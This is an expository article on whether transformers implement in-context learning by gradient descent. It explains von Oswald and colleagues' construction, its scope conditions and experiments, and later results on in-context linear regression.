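# Transformer equivalence claims: what the titles say and what the theorems prove

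## Attention, equivalence proofs and the scope of a claim

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text, and processes its positions together. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and most large language models now use some version of it. Why it works as well as it does remains partly unclear. Some researchers have tried to explain it by proving equivalences, meaning that a transformer or some part of one performs the same computation as an older method with a settled theory. Candidates include recurrent neural networks, support vector machines and gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to lower the error.

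The central theorem of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) concerns a single attention layer, the component that moves information between positions, with an operation called the softmax removed. The layer receives numerical examples, each consisting of an input joined to its answer, and then a new input. Its weights can be chosen so that its answer for the new input is exactly the one a linear model would give after one step of gradient descent on those examples. The theorem therefore shows that one altered layer can be constructed to do this, whereas the title claims that transformers learn this way. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from a prompt. How much the difference matters depends on what the layer does and what is lost by removing the softmax.

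### What a transformer layer computes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 numbers. The model then adds to each vector another one that encodes the token's position. This gives the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$.

An attention layer multiplies each $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for how much position $j$ should contribute to position $i$. Softmax attention turns these scores into weights and averages the values:

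$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The weights are positive and sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which stalls training. In a model that generates text, the sums run only over positions up to and including $i$, so that no prediction depends on later words.

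Most layers run several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight per layer. A further matrix combines their outputs, and the layer adds the result to the vector that came in. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a layer modifies its input instead of replacing it. A small feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then applies the same two matrices, with a nonlinear step between them, to each position separately. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, write the whole layer as $T(x) = f(A(x) + x)$, where $A$ is the attention, the only part that carries information from one position to another, and $f$ is the per-position part.

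A transformer is a stack of such layers, each with a normalization step that keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The original had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

### What changes without the softmax

Drop the exponential and the division, and the attention output becomes a plain weighted sum, which the rules of matrix multiplication allow one to regroup:

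$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j v_j (k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big) q_i$$

The bracket is a single matrix that depends on the tokens in the context but not on the query, so the output is now a linear function of the query, and doubling the query doubles the output. This is not true with softmax. Doubling the query in the example above changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0 and raises the largest weight from 0.67 to about 0.87, but the output is still an average of the same values. The name "linear attention" can be slightly misleading because the layer as a whole is not linear in its tokens. Each token enters as query, key and value, so doubling every token multiplies the attention output by eight.

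The linear form is much easier to analyze mathematically, because a matrix that is built from the context and then applied to a new input looks a lot like a linear model fitted to data. Most of the gradient-descent argument depends on that resemblance. Von Oswald and colleagues first describe removing the softmax as their only departure from the standard layer, then in an appendix call it "a major departure from classic Transformers". Both descriptions are fair, since the softmax is one operation, but a single layer that kept it did not match gradient descent in their tests.

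Katharopoulos and colleagues use a milder variant. They keep the division, so the weights still sum to one, but replace the exponential of the dot product with a product of feature maps, $\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed function that turns one vector into another. The sums regroup in the same way:

$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_j \left(\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)\right) v_j}{\sum_j \phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)} = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}\right)\phi(q_i)}{\phi(q_i) \cdot \sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

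A feature map needs infinitely many entries to reproduce the exponential exactly, so this rewriting does not give a practical shortcut for ordinary softmax attention.

The term "linear transformer" has different meanings in different papers. Katharopoulos and colleagues use it for a full model with feed-forward networks and this kind of attention. A tutorial on ICLR Blogposts, a site for explanatory articles attached to a machine learning conference, uses it for what remains after also removing the normalization, the embedding layer, the feed-forward network and all heads but one.

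### In-context learning, in two kinds of model

In-context learning (ICL) means that a model does a task better because its prompt contains examples of it, with no change to the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* to describe GPT-3, which could often continue a pattern when given worked examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100. They deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned anything new from the prompt or only recognized a task it had already seen in training.

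A text prompt of this sort might be "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", with "dog" as a good continuation. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives this example, then studies a cleaner version of the problem. Suppose the prompt is 1, 3, 4, 12, 2 and the model must predict the next number. The pairs follow the rule "multiply by three", so the answer is 6. In the paper's experiments, the inputs were vectors of 20 numbers and the hidden rule was a random list of 20 multipliers, with a new list drawn for each prompt. The model received the numbers directly as vectors, not as typed digits.

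Different models handle the two prompts. GPT-3 is a pretrained language model. Its developers trained it to predict the next token of ordinary text, and its ability to use examples was a by-product. Garg and colleagues trained their main model from scratch on nothing but sequences of inputs and answers from one family of functions. It had 9.5 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. "ICL-trained model" is a convenient name for this second kind of network, and von Oswald's group used the same general recipe in its experiments.

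In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi emphasise the difference between models trained for in-context learning (ICL) and models pretrained on web text. An ICL-trained model is trained on the same family of tasks that it is tested on, and every sequence has the same layout of pairs followed by a question, whereas web text has neither of these features. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi conclude that it is misleading to call both kinds of model "transformers" and to call what both do "in-context learning". That seems right as a matter of vocabulary, but whether the two kinds of model work in similar ways inside is an empirical question.

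### Identities, constructions and limits

Proofs in this literature come in three forms, and they support different conclusions.

An exact identity is an equation between two computations that holds for every input within a stated scope. The regrouping of sums above is an example. Its two sides are equal for any weights and tokens, provided that the attention has the feature-map form. Such an identity applies to trained and untrained models alike, so it gives no information about what a particular model learned in training.

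A construction result proves that some choice of weights makes a model compute a given algorithm, so the architecture can implement it. The proof usually specifies those weights and checks that they work, as in the gradient-descent theorem. The result does not establish whether training would find such weights.

A limit result describes what some quantity approaches as training time, the size of the weights or the size of the model goes to infinity. The comparison of transformers with support vector machines relies on such a result. The theorem can be correct without establishing how close a model comes to the limit after a finite amount of training, just as 1/t approaches zero but never reaches it. Applying the theorem to an actual model also requires knowing how fast the quantity approaches its limit.

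Constructions are probably the easiest of these to over-read, because the same English sentence can describe what a thing can do or what it does. For example, the invented sentence "Two-layer transformers sort lists" could mean that some choice of weights makes a two-layer transformer sort lists, that training finds such weights, or that every trained two-layer transformer sorts lists, including one trained only on newspaper articles. Writing down one set of weights that works proves the first claim. The second needs training runs, preferably from many random starts, or a proof that training converges to such weights. A single newspaper model that cannot sort refutes the third claim but not the first two.

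The gradient-descent paper makes both kinds of claim. Von Oswald and colleagues title one section with the statement that linear attention *can* emulate gradient descent, which they show by construction, and the next with the statement that trained transformers *do* mimic it on linear regression tasks, which they find experimentally (the italics are theirs). The paper's title, "Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent", is their name for a much broader hypothesis about transformers trained on sequence prediction in general, not for the theorem.

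Shen and colleagues distinguish two claims more formally. The universal claim is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any weights resulting from pretraining and any well-defined task. The existence claim is that, for a given task, there are weights that make the two equivalent. They argue that work on the existence claim gives little support to the universal one.

### Five questions about scope

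A scope condition is a restriction under which a result was proved or observed. You can find most of the important ones by asking five questions, each of which has a definite answer for the gradient-descent theorem.

1. Which architecture does the result cover? In the theorem, one attention layer with one head and no softmax.
2. Which data and which task? Numerical pairs, with input and answer already joined in a single token, and a linear regression to solve.
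3. How did the model get its weights? The authors chose them by hand.
4. Does the result hold for some weights or for all? For some.
5. Equal in what sense? The layer's output is identical to the result of one gradient step, for every set of examples.

Shen and colleagues propose a strict test for whether an algorithm that uses a set of examples to change a model's weights is equivalent to in-context learning. It is equivalent if and only if the changed model, given a new input alone, produces the same output as the unchanged model given the examples followed by that input. This must hold for every choice of examples and input.

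Experiments usually establish something weaker. Garg and colleagues found that their trained model's error was close to that of least squares, the best possible method for their problem. The model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, where least squares reaches zero, and 0.0006 after 40. They also ruled out simple memorization, since reusing the best of the 32 million rules from training would have left an error of around 0.2. But two procedures can have similar average errors without giving the same answer on each prompt, and they can give the same answers by different internal steps. Von Oswald and colleagues raised the second possibility about their own comparison of predictions, so they also compared the weights.

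### Generic claims

A title like "Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent" answers none of the five questions, partly because it is a generic claim, a sentence about a whole class without "all", "some" or "most". Philosophers of language have found such sentences hard to analyse. Their form does not determine how many members of the class must have the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are. "Dogs are mammals", however, seems to require that every dog be a mammal.

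The bare plural "transformers" could refer to a single softmax-free layer or a 96-layer language model, with weights that were set by hand, trained for in-context learning or pretrained. It also doesn't specify whether the claim covers some transformers or all of them. "In-context" doesn't specify the task or data. "By", like "are" in "Transformers are RNNs", could mean an identity, a resemblance in behaviour or a tendency in the limit. Specialists may fill these gaps from memory, but other readers tend to assume a broader claim. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that people rate a generic conclusion as applying more widely than the same conclusion in the past tense or with a hedge.

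A generic title can still be true. If it works like the sentence about ticks, a modest number of transformers that behave as described might be enough. But nobody can check it without the missing conditions, which a single text may include in one place and omit in another. *Context Collapse* (2026) says in one place that transformers "emulate gradient-based learning" through internal updates analogous to gradient descent, and elsewhere attributes the finding to transformers trained on regression tasks.

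## "Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent": the theorem and the experiments

Von Oswald and colleagues released their paper in 2022 and published a revised version at ICML in 2023. In a footnote to the first version, they joke that "an overconfident Transformer" came up with the title when asked to summarize the abstract. The proof of Proposition 1, the theorem behind the title, needs only some matrix algebra.

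### A gradient step as a change of labels

Suppose there are $N$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and a linear model that predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$. The squared loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent from a starting weight $W_0$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weight by

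$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

Each example pushes the weight in proportion to the model's current error on it.

An attention layer can't carry out this update literally. Its own weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, and all it can change is the tokens. The proof gets around this by moving the step from the weights to the data. After the step, the error on example $i$ is

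$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x_i - y_i = W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The left side applies the step to the weight. The right side keeps the old weight and instead subtracts $\Delta W x_i$, the part that the step accounts for, from each label $y_i$. Since the two sides are equal, changing the labels this way has the same effect on the loss as taking the step.

### The matrices

Each token in the construction holds an input and its label together, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. A linear attention layer with one head, including the residual connection and the output matrix $P$, computes

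$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i)^{\top} W_Q e_j$$

Von Oswald and colleagues choose these weights:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

The key and query matrices blank out the label, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs, $x_i^{\top}x_j$. The value matrix blanks out the input and puts the model's error on that example, $W_0x_i - y_i$, in the label's place. The layer therefore adds nothing to the input part of token $j$, and to its label it adds

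$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}x_j = -\Delta W x_j$$

This change of label replaces a gradient step. The query goes through the same computation. Its label slot starts at $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$, which is zero if $W_0$ is zero, and ends at $-(W_0+\Delta W)\,x_{\text{test}}$. Flipping the sign of the final value gives the updated linear model's prediction.

Other matrices would work equally well. The output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$, and scaling the first up and the second down by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

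### An example with two data points

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y = 2x$. The starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The query is 3, so the true answer is 6.

For gradient descent, the errors are −2 and −4. The step is $\Delta W = \frac{0.1}{2}(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = 0.5$, and the prediction for 3 is 1.5.

For linear attention, the keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3, so the scores are 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4, so the weighted sum is $3(-2) + 6(-4) = -30$. Multiplying by $\eta/N = 0.05$ gives −1.5, and changing the sign gives 1.5.

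The layer also changes the labels of the two examples from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. A second layer with the same matrices uses these new labels to update the prediction to 2.625. A second step of gradient descent gives the same prediction, since it raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.875. Stacking $K$ such layers gives $K$ steps of gradient descent.

With the same keys and query, softmax attention turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. Averaging the original labels, 2 and 4, with these weights gives about 3.9. This is closer to the correct answer of 6 than the gradient-descent model's 1.5, but the weighted average always stays between 2 and 4, whatever the query. For a query of 30, the gradient-descent model predicts 15, while softmax attention gives 4. An output matrix can widen this range, but the output is still bounded. Scaling the outputs so that 3.9 becomes 6 gives only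 about 6.1 for the query of 30, where the correct answer is 60.

With a starting weight of zero, the linear prediction is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{test}})$, a sum of the labels weighted by how similar each input is to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Garg and colleagues used nearly the same formula, without the learning rate, as a baseline for their trained transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the connection to kernel smoothing in an appendix but argue that it comes from looking at only one layer, because stacked layers can keep reducing the error and a single round of smoothing can't. That seems correct, so "gradient descent" is only one of several accurate names for what the single layer does, and the case for preferring it depends mostly on the deeper models.

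### The scope conditions

The theorem and the experiments around it differ from an ordinary language model in more ways than the missing softmax.

| | Proposition 1 | A typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Raw dot products | Softmax of the dot products |
| Size | One layer, one head | Dozens of layers with many heads |
| Other components | No feed-forward network or normalization | Both, in every layer |
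| Tokens | Input and label in the same token | One word or word piece per token, with nothing marked as a label |
| Query | Left out of the keys and values | Every position attends to itself too |
| Order | Every example attends to all the others | Positions attend only to earlier ones |
| Task | A linear model with squared error | Whatever the text calls for |
| Step size | $\eta$ and the number of examples, both fixed in $P$ | No counterpart |
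| Starting point | $W_0$, stored in the value matrix and the query token | No counterpart |
| Origin of the weights | Chosen by hand | Training on text |

Von Oswald and colleagues call the missing softmax their "first (and only) departure", but soon afterwards they mention another. They leave out the query, a change they describe as "a minor deviation from full self-attention". They can put the query back if $W_0$ is close to zero, because the query's value is then also close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum. This would not work with softmax. In the example, the query's score with itself is 9, so it would get about 95 percent of the weight and pull the output down to about 0.2.

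Some of the other conditions also limit the result. Since $P$ depends on the number of examples, weights set for one prompt length take a proportionally larger step on a longer prompt. The layer also has to receive each input already joined to its label, and joining them is a fairly large part of the task when the prompt is ordinary text. The matrices compute the gradient of squared error only, so a different loss would need a different construction.

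Akyürek and colleagues published a parallel construction in 2022. Von Oswald and colleagues describe it as using a chain of transformer layers, including the feed-forward networks, to implement a gradient step with weight decay, an added term that shrinks the weights. This is closer to a full transformer, but they say it isn't clear whether training produces such weights. Their own construction is simple enough to compare with a trained layer, matrix by matrix.

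### One trained linear layer

In most of the experiments, each task had ten examples. The inputs were vectors of ten numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the labels were a random linear function of the inputs, with no noise. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on batches of 2,048 new tasks, starting from very small weights and scoring only its answer to the query. For comparison, they took the layer from Proposition 1 with $W_0 = 0$ and searched for the learning rate that gave the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

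The trained and constructed layers reached the same loss, about 0.2. On 10,000 further tasks, their predictions agreed almost perfectly, as did the rates at which those predictions changed with the query. For a linear layer, that rate fully determines the implied model. Rescaling the trained weights and averaging them with the constructed ones produced a layer with the same loss as either. The two layers still behaved alike when the inputs or the hidden weights were enlarged beyond the training range, although both got worse with larger inputs.

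The best evidence in the paper is that training found the weights the authors had written down, up to a change of scale that doesn't affect the output. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial repeated the experiment and found the same convergence at every prompt length it tested. It also derived a formula for the best learning rate, and the trained layer matched the loss at that rate without being given a learning rate.

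The loss diverges if you apply either the trained layer or the gradient-descent layer repeatedly, because both have a step size tuned for a single step. Von Oswald and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.75 and saw both losses fall steadily for 50 steps. In the ICLR Blogposts runs, the factor had to be slightly lower, at 0.70, because 0.75 did not damp the updates enough.

The match depends on the training. When trained on a fixed set of very few tasks (the smallest set had 128), the layer did not match gradient descent, but with more than 2,048 tasks it matched almost perfectly. Some runs with one head made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped. Adding a second head removed most of this instability.

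The layer has also learned a rather weak method. Ten noise-free examples are enough to determine ten unknown weights, so an exact solver would have no error, while one gradient step leaves a loss of 0.2. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that a gradient step is the best update available to a layer with so little capacity. If that's right, the layer learned gradient descent because it couldn't implement anything better, and the result gives little reason to expect a larger network to do the same.

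The behaviour may not be specific to attention. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial ran the same comparison on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. LSTMs that read the sequence in one direction never matched the gradient step. With two or more layers reading in both directions, their predictions came close enough that the tutorial does not rule out equivalence, though it calls the result inconclusive.

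### Deeper linear models and GD++

If each layer takes one gradient step, a two-layer model should match two steps of gradient descent. In a figure caption, von Oswald and colleagues write that their results confirm this for $K$ layers and $K$ steps. But in the text, they report that trained models with several layers generally do better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

To account for the difference, they introduced a variant called GD++. Besides taking a gradient step on the labels, each layer also transforms the inputs:

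$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

Here $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the inputs, and $\gamma$ is a single number fitted to the model. One linear attention head can perform both operations at once, with a slightly different value matrix and $-\gamma$ in the part of $P$ that acts on the inputs.

This transformation can help because the squared loss is usually steep in some directions and shallow in others. A single learning rate has to be small enough for the steep directions, which makes progress in the shallow ones slow. The eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$ measure the steepness, and GD++ turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which reduces the large ones much more than the small ones. For tasks with 25 examples, the paper reports extreme eigenvalues of 0.097 and 7.712 and a fitted $\gamma$ of 0.099. With these values, the formula lowers the ratio of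 steepest to shallowest from about 80 to about 16. The paper presents this as a heuristic explanation that doesn't fully capture the statistics of the tasks.

GD++ fits the trained models well. A two-layer model that used the same weights twice resembled plain gradient descent early in training, then moved away from it and aligned with GD++, both in its predictions and, after rescaling, in its weights. A model with ten repeated layers gave similar results. For a five-layer model with separate weights, GD++ needed a fitted learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then again agreed almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero. But averaging this model's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, except for some random initializations, and the predictions matched less well far outside the training range.

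The authors chose GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, so the match calls for some caution. Still, a method with ten parameters is unlikely to reproduce a five-layer network's answers on thousands of tasks by luck. A linear-attention network trained on regression seems to run an iterative method whose core is a gradient step. It is less clear that "gradient descent" is the right name for that method. The authors note that the input transformation resembles the first terms of a series for inverting a matrix, and matrix inversion would solve the regression outright. Later work compares trained transformers with second-order methods directly.

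### Feed-forward networks and curves

A gradient step on a linear model can't fit a curve, so von Oswald and colleagues put a feed-forward network before the attention layer to transform the linear model's inputs. They tested whether the combined model could predict a point on a sine wave of random amplitude and phase, given ten other points from the same wave. The model mapped each point to 40 numbers, passed these through a feed-forward network with 160 hidden units, and then applied one linear attention layer.

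The comparison model used the attention weights from Proposition 1, and training could change only the step size and the parts before those weights. Both models started from the same random initialization and ended with nearly the same loss. Their curves looked very similar before and after the update.

So the model did not learn a noticeably different solution when its attention weights were free. This experiment extends the result from lines to curves, but the attention is still a single layer without softmax. The authors point out that the evidence is also weaker than for the linear tasks. For a curve, comparing predictions and their slopes at a point covers only the first two terms of an approximation to the learned function.

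### Putting the softmax back

The authors found no learning rate or initialization that let a single softmax head match the gradient step. Adding a second head greatly improved both the loss and the agreement with gradient descent, but matching gradient descent's loss was still difficult.

Their explanation is that $e^s$ is close to $1+s$ when $s$ is small, so a softmax head with small scores computes roughly what a linear head does, plus an unwanted constant that a second head can subtract. The trained weights support this. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled and added the two heads' key-query matrices, the off-diagonal entries almost cancelled and left a nearly diagonal matrix, as in Proposition 1.

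The approximation is inexact, partly because it treats the two heads' denominators as equal. To first order, a softmax weight is $\frac{1}{N}(1 + s_i - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score, so subtracting two heads leaves scores measured from their average rather than from zero. With inputs centred on zero this makes little difference on average, but with only ten examples it may account for some of the remaining gap. The approximation also requires small scores. In the example above the scores were 3 and 6, and for a score of 6 it replaces $e^6 \approx 403$ with $1 + 6 = 7$.

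The authors also tried LayerNorm, the usual normalization step, with linear attention. It too reduced performance and agreement with gradient descent, although the normalized model did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training. They conclude that softmax and LayerNorm are not the best choices for these small regression tasks and speculate, without testing it, that these losses are negligible in deep, wide models.

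Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, give a reason to doubt that the approximation carries over to ordinary softmax transformers. They trained more than 30 small ones from scratch, with up to 18 layers, on functions of the form $ax + b$. Many had almost no error on functions like those in training. They then drew $a$ and $b$ from wider distributions but kept the inputs the same. For a model with 12 layers and eight heads, the squared error rose to 2.9 when the distributions were five times as wide and 73.5 when they were ten times as wide. Always answering zero would give errors of about 52 and 199, so the model's error rose from about 6 percent of this baseline to 37 percent.

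Gradient descent from zero would not behave like this, because multiplying all the labels by ten also multiplies its prediction by ten, so its error stays the same fraction of the error from always answering zero. The same is true of GD++ and least squares. In a similar test, von Oswald and colleagues enlarged the hidden weights, and their linear layer had the same loss as gradient descent.

Naim and colleagues observed that their models' predictions never went beyond certain "boundary values", and conjecture that the models had memorized the largest and smallest values from training. They conclude that none of the models used linear regression. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports, since a network could approximate regression closely within the range it saw in training and fail outside it. But the results show that these softmax models had not learned the general procedure.

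### Separate tokens

Most studies of in-context regression give the model inputs and labels as separate, alternating tokens. For this format, Proposition 2 in von Oswald and colleagues' paper states that one attention layer, linear or softmax, can use position information to copy each label into the token that holds its input. The next layer then receives the joined tokens that Proposition 1 requires.

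A two-layer model trained on separate tokens matched the loss of one gradient step, not two. Training took about ten times as long and varied a lot between random starts. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. This fits the idea that the first layer copies the next token and the second takes the gradient step.

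The authors could not get this to work with linear attention in both layers, so they put the softmax back into the first. The softmax had interfered with the gradient step in earlier tests, but here the model needed it to prepare the data. An ordinary language model has softmax in every layer. The copying also runs from a label back to the input before it. A text-generating model can't do this because a position can't use later ones, so it would have to copy the input forward into the label's token. The experiment removes the assumption of joined tokens, but only for a network that differs from a standard one in both of these ways, and the authors call the findings preliminary.

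### The abstracts, the hypothesis and the caveat

In the first abstract, von Oswald and colleagues "argue" that training transformers on auto-regressive tasks can be closely related to gradient-based meta-learning. In auto-regressive tasks, a model predicts each item from the ones before it, and meta-learning means training a model to learn new tasks quickly. In the ICML abstract, they changed "argue" to "suggest", which makes the claim more tentative but no narrower. The more important qualification was already in the first abstract, where they claim a mechanistic understanding "at least in the domain of regression problems". But the sentence before it, which describes trained transformers as implementing gradient descent in their forward pass, is easier to quote and has no such restriction.

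Hypothesis 1, which has the same name as the paper, is broader than either abstract. It states that in transformers trained on auto-regressive tasks, in-context learning "is implemented by gradient-based optimization" of a loss that the model constructs from its context. It does not mention linear attention or regression. Even the regression experiments test it only in part, because in the main setup the authors scored only the answer to the query in each sequence, not every next item.

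Immediately before stating the hypothesis, the authors caution that their findings explain only "a limited part of a complex process" and that gradient descent may be one of many methods behind in-context learning. These caveats are compatible with the hypothesis if it is a conjecture for others to test. In the discussion, they say their results are restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems, and they leave larger models and language modeling to further research.

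## Later results on in-context linear regression

Von Oswald and colleagues gave one set of weights that makes a linear attention layer take a gradient step, and their training runs ended close to it. This left open whether other weights would do better and whether training has to end there. Three papers from 2023 answered much of this for a single layer and Gaussian data, largely in favor of gradient descent. Later work on deeper models with softmax has mostly reached the opposite conclusion.

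### What a single linear layer converges to

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) assumes that inputs and hidden weights follow a standard normal distribution and that the labels are noisy. It proves that any layer weights with the lowest possible training loss make the layer take one gradient step from zero. The learning rate depends on the distribution of tasks but is the same for every prompt.

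The proof rewrites the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector implied by the layer's predictions and the ridge regression solution. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, is the best possible predictor for this data. It needs a matrix inverse, and the layer can only add and multiply, so the layer can't reduce the distance to zero. The gradient step gives the smallest distance the layer can achieve. This supports von Oswald's suggestion that a gradient step is the best update available to such a small model.

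Mahankali and colleagues also considered training labels generated by a random neural network. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model because it can't fit a nonlinear one, so the algorithm here depends more on the architecture than on the task.

The distribution of the inputs matters more. If inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a plain gradient step predicts poorly. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, showed that the best layer then multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix, a technique called preconditioning. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, found the same solution. If $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $N$ the number of examples in each training prompt and $M$ the number in the test prompt,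 the layer predicts

$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I$$

When the two inputs have variances 9 and 1 and the prompt contains ten examples, the layer multiplies the gradient by about 0.09 in the first direction and 0.48 in the second. Least squares would make a similar correction but calculate it from each prompt, whereas the layer stores one correction in its weights and applies it to every prompt.

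Zhang and colleagues also proved that training reaches this solution. Their theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on infinitely many tasks. It also assumes a random start with most blocks of the weight matrices at zero and the rest below a certain size. They leave other starting points to future work.

The optimal layer can still be quite inaccurate. For standard normal inputs of dimension $d$, and training and test prompts that each contain $N$ examples, their formula implies that the layer fails to explain a fraction $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$ of the variance in the labels. When $d = 10$, that is 52 percent with ten examples and 10 percent with a hundred. Longer test prompts alone don't remove the error, because part of it depends on the length of the training prompts.

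The theorems differ in their assumptions:

| | Depth | Inputs | Hidden weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | One layer | Standard normal | Standard normal, noisy labels | Every global minimum is one gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | One layer | Gaussian, covariance $\Sigma$ | Standard normal | A global minimum is one preconditioned step |
| Zhang and colleagues | One layer | Gaussian, covariance $\Lambda$ | Standard normal | Gradient flow reaches such a minimum from certain starts |
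| Ahn and colleagues | Two layers, most weights fixed | Standard normal | Standard normal | The best weights of this form take two steps, with a step size for each coordinate |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any number of layers, some weights fixed | Gaussian, covariance $\Sigma$ | Gaussian, covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Certain critical points are preconditioned gradient methods |

The results for deeper models are weaker than they may look. In the two-layer theorem, Ahn and colleagues fix most of the weights in a pattern that makes each layer take a preconditioned gradient step, whatever values the remaining weights have. The theorem therefore compares only gradient methods, and it can't show that the best two-layer model without this restriction would use one.

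For more layers, they identify critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. A critical point can be a minimum, but it can also be a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some direction. One critical point, under a looser restriction on the weights, corresponds to GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions. In their experiments, trained three-layer models had the predicted structure and a loss close to zero, which suggests that these points may be global minima.

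### Newton's iteration

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that full transformers learn a different kind of algorithm. Gradient descent is a first-order method because it uses only the slope of the loss. A second-order method also uses the curvature, which for linear regression is the matrix $S = X^{\top}X$, where the rows of $X$ are now the inputs. Least squares requires the inverse of $S$. Newton's iteration approximates this inverse by repeating

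$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

Suppose there is only one input variable and $S$ is 4, so the inverse is 0.25. Starting from 0.1, the iteration gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each iteration squares the relative error, which falls from 60 percent to 36, 13, 1.7 and 0.03 percent. Gradient descent from zero on the same problem, with a learning rate of 0.1, multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step, so the error is 60 percent after one step, 36 after two, 13 after four and 0.03 after 16.

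In this example, $k$ Newton iterations give the same answer as $2^k$ gradient steps. The same is true for matrices if $M_0$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. (Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$, which changes the details.) The two methods can therefore produce the same predictions on the way to the same solution, so a close match with one at a single layer doesn't rule out the other. The useful comparison is how far the predictions move from one layer to the next.

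Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on regression tasks with 20 input variables and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and trained a separate output layer on each layer's internal vectors to see what the model could predict at that depth. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the model's.

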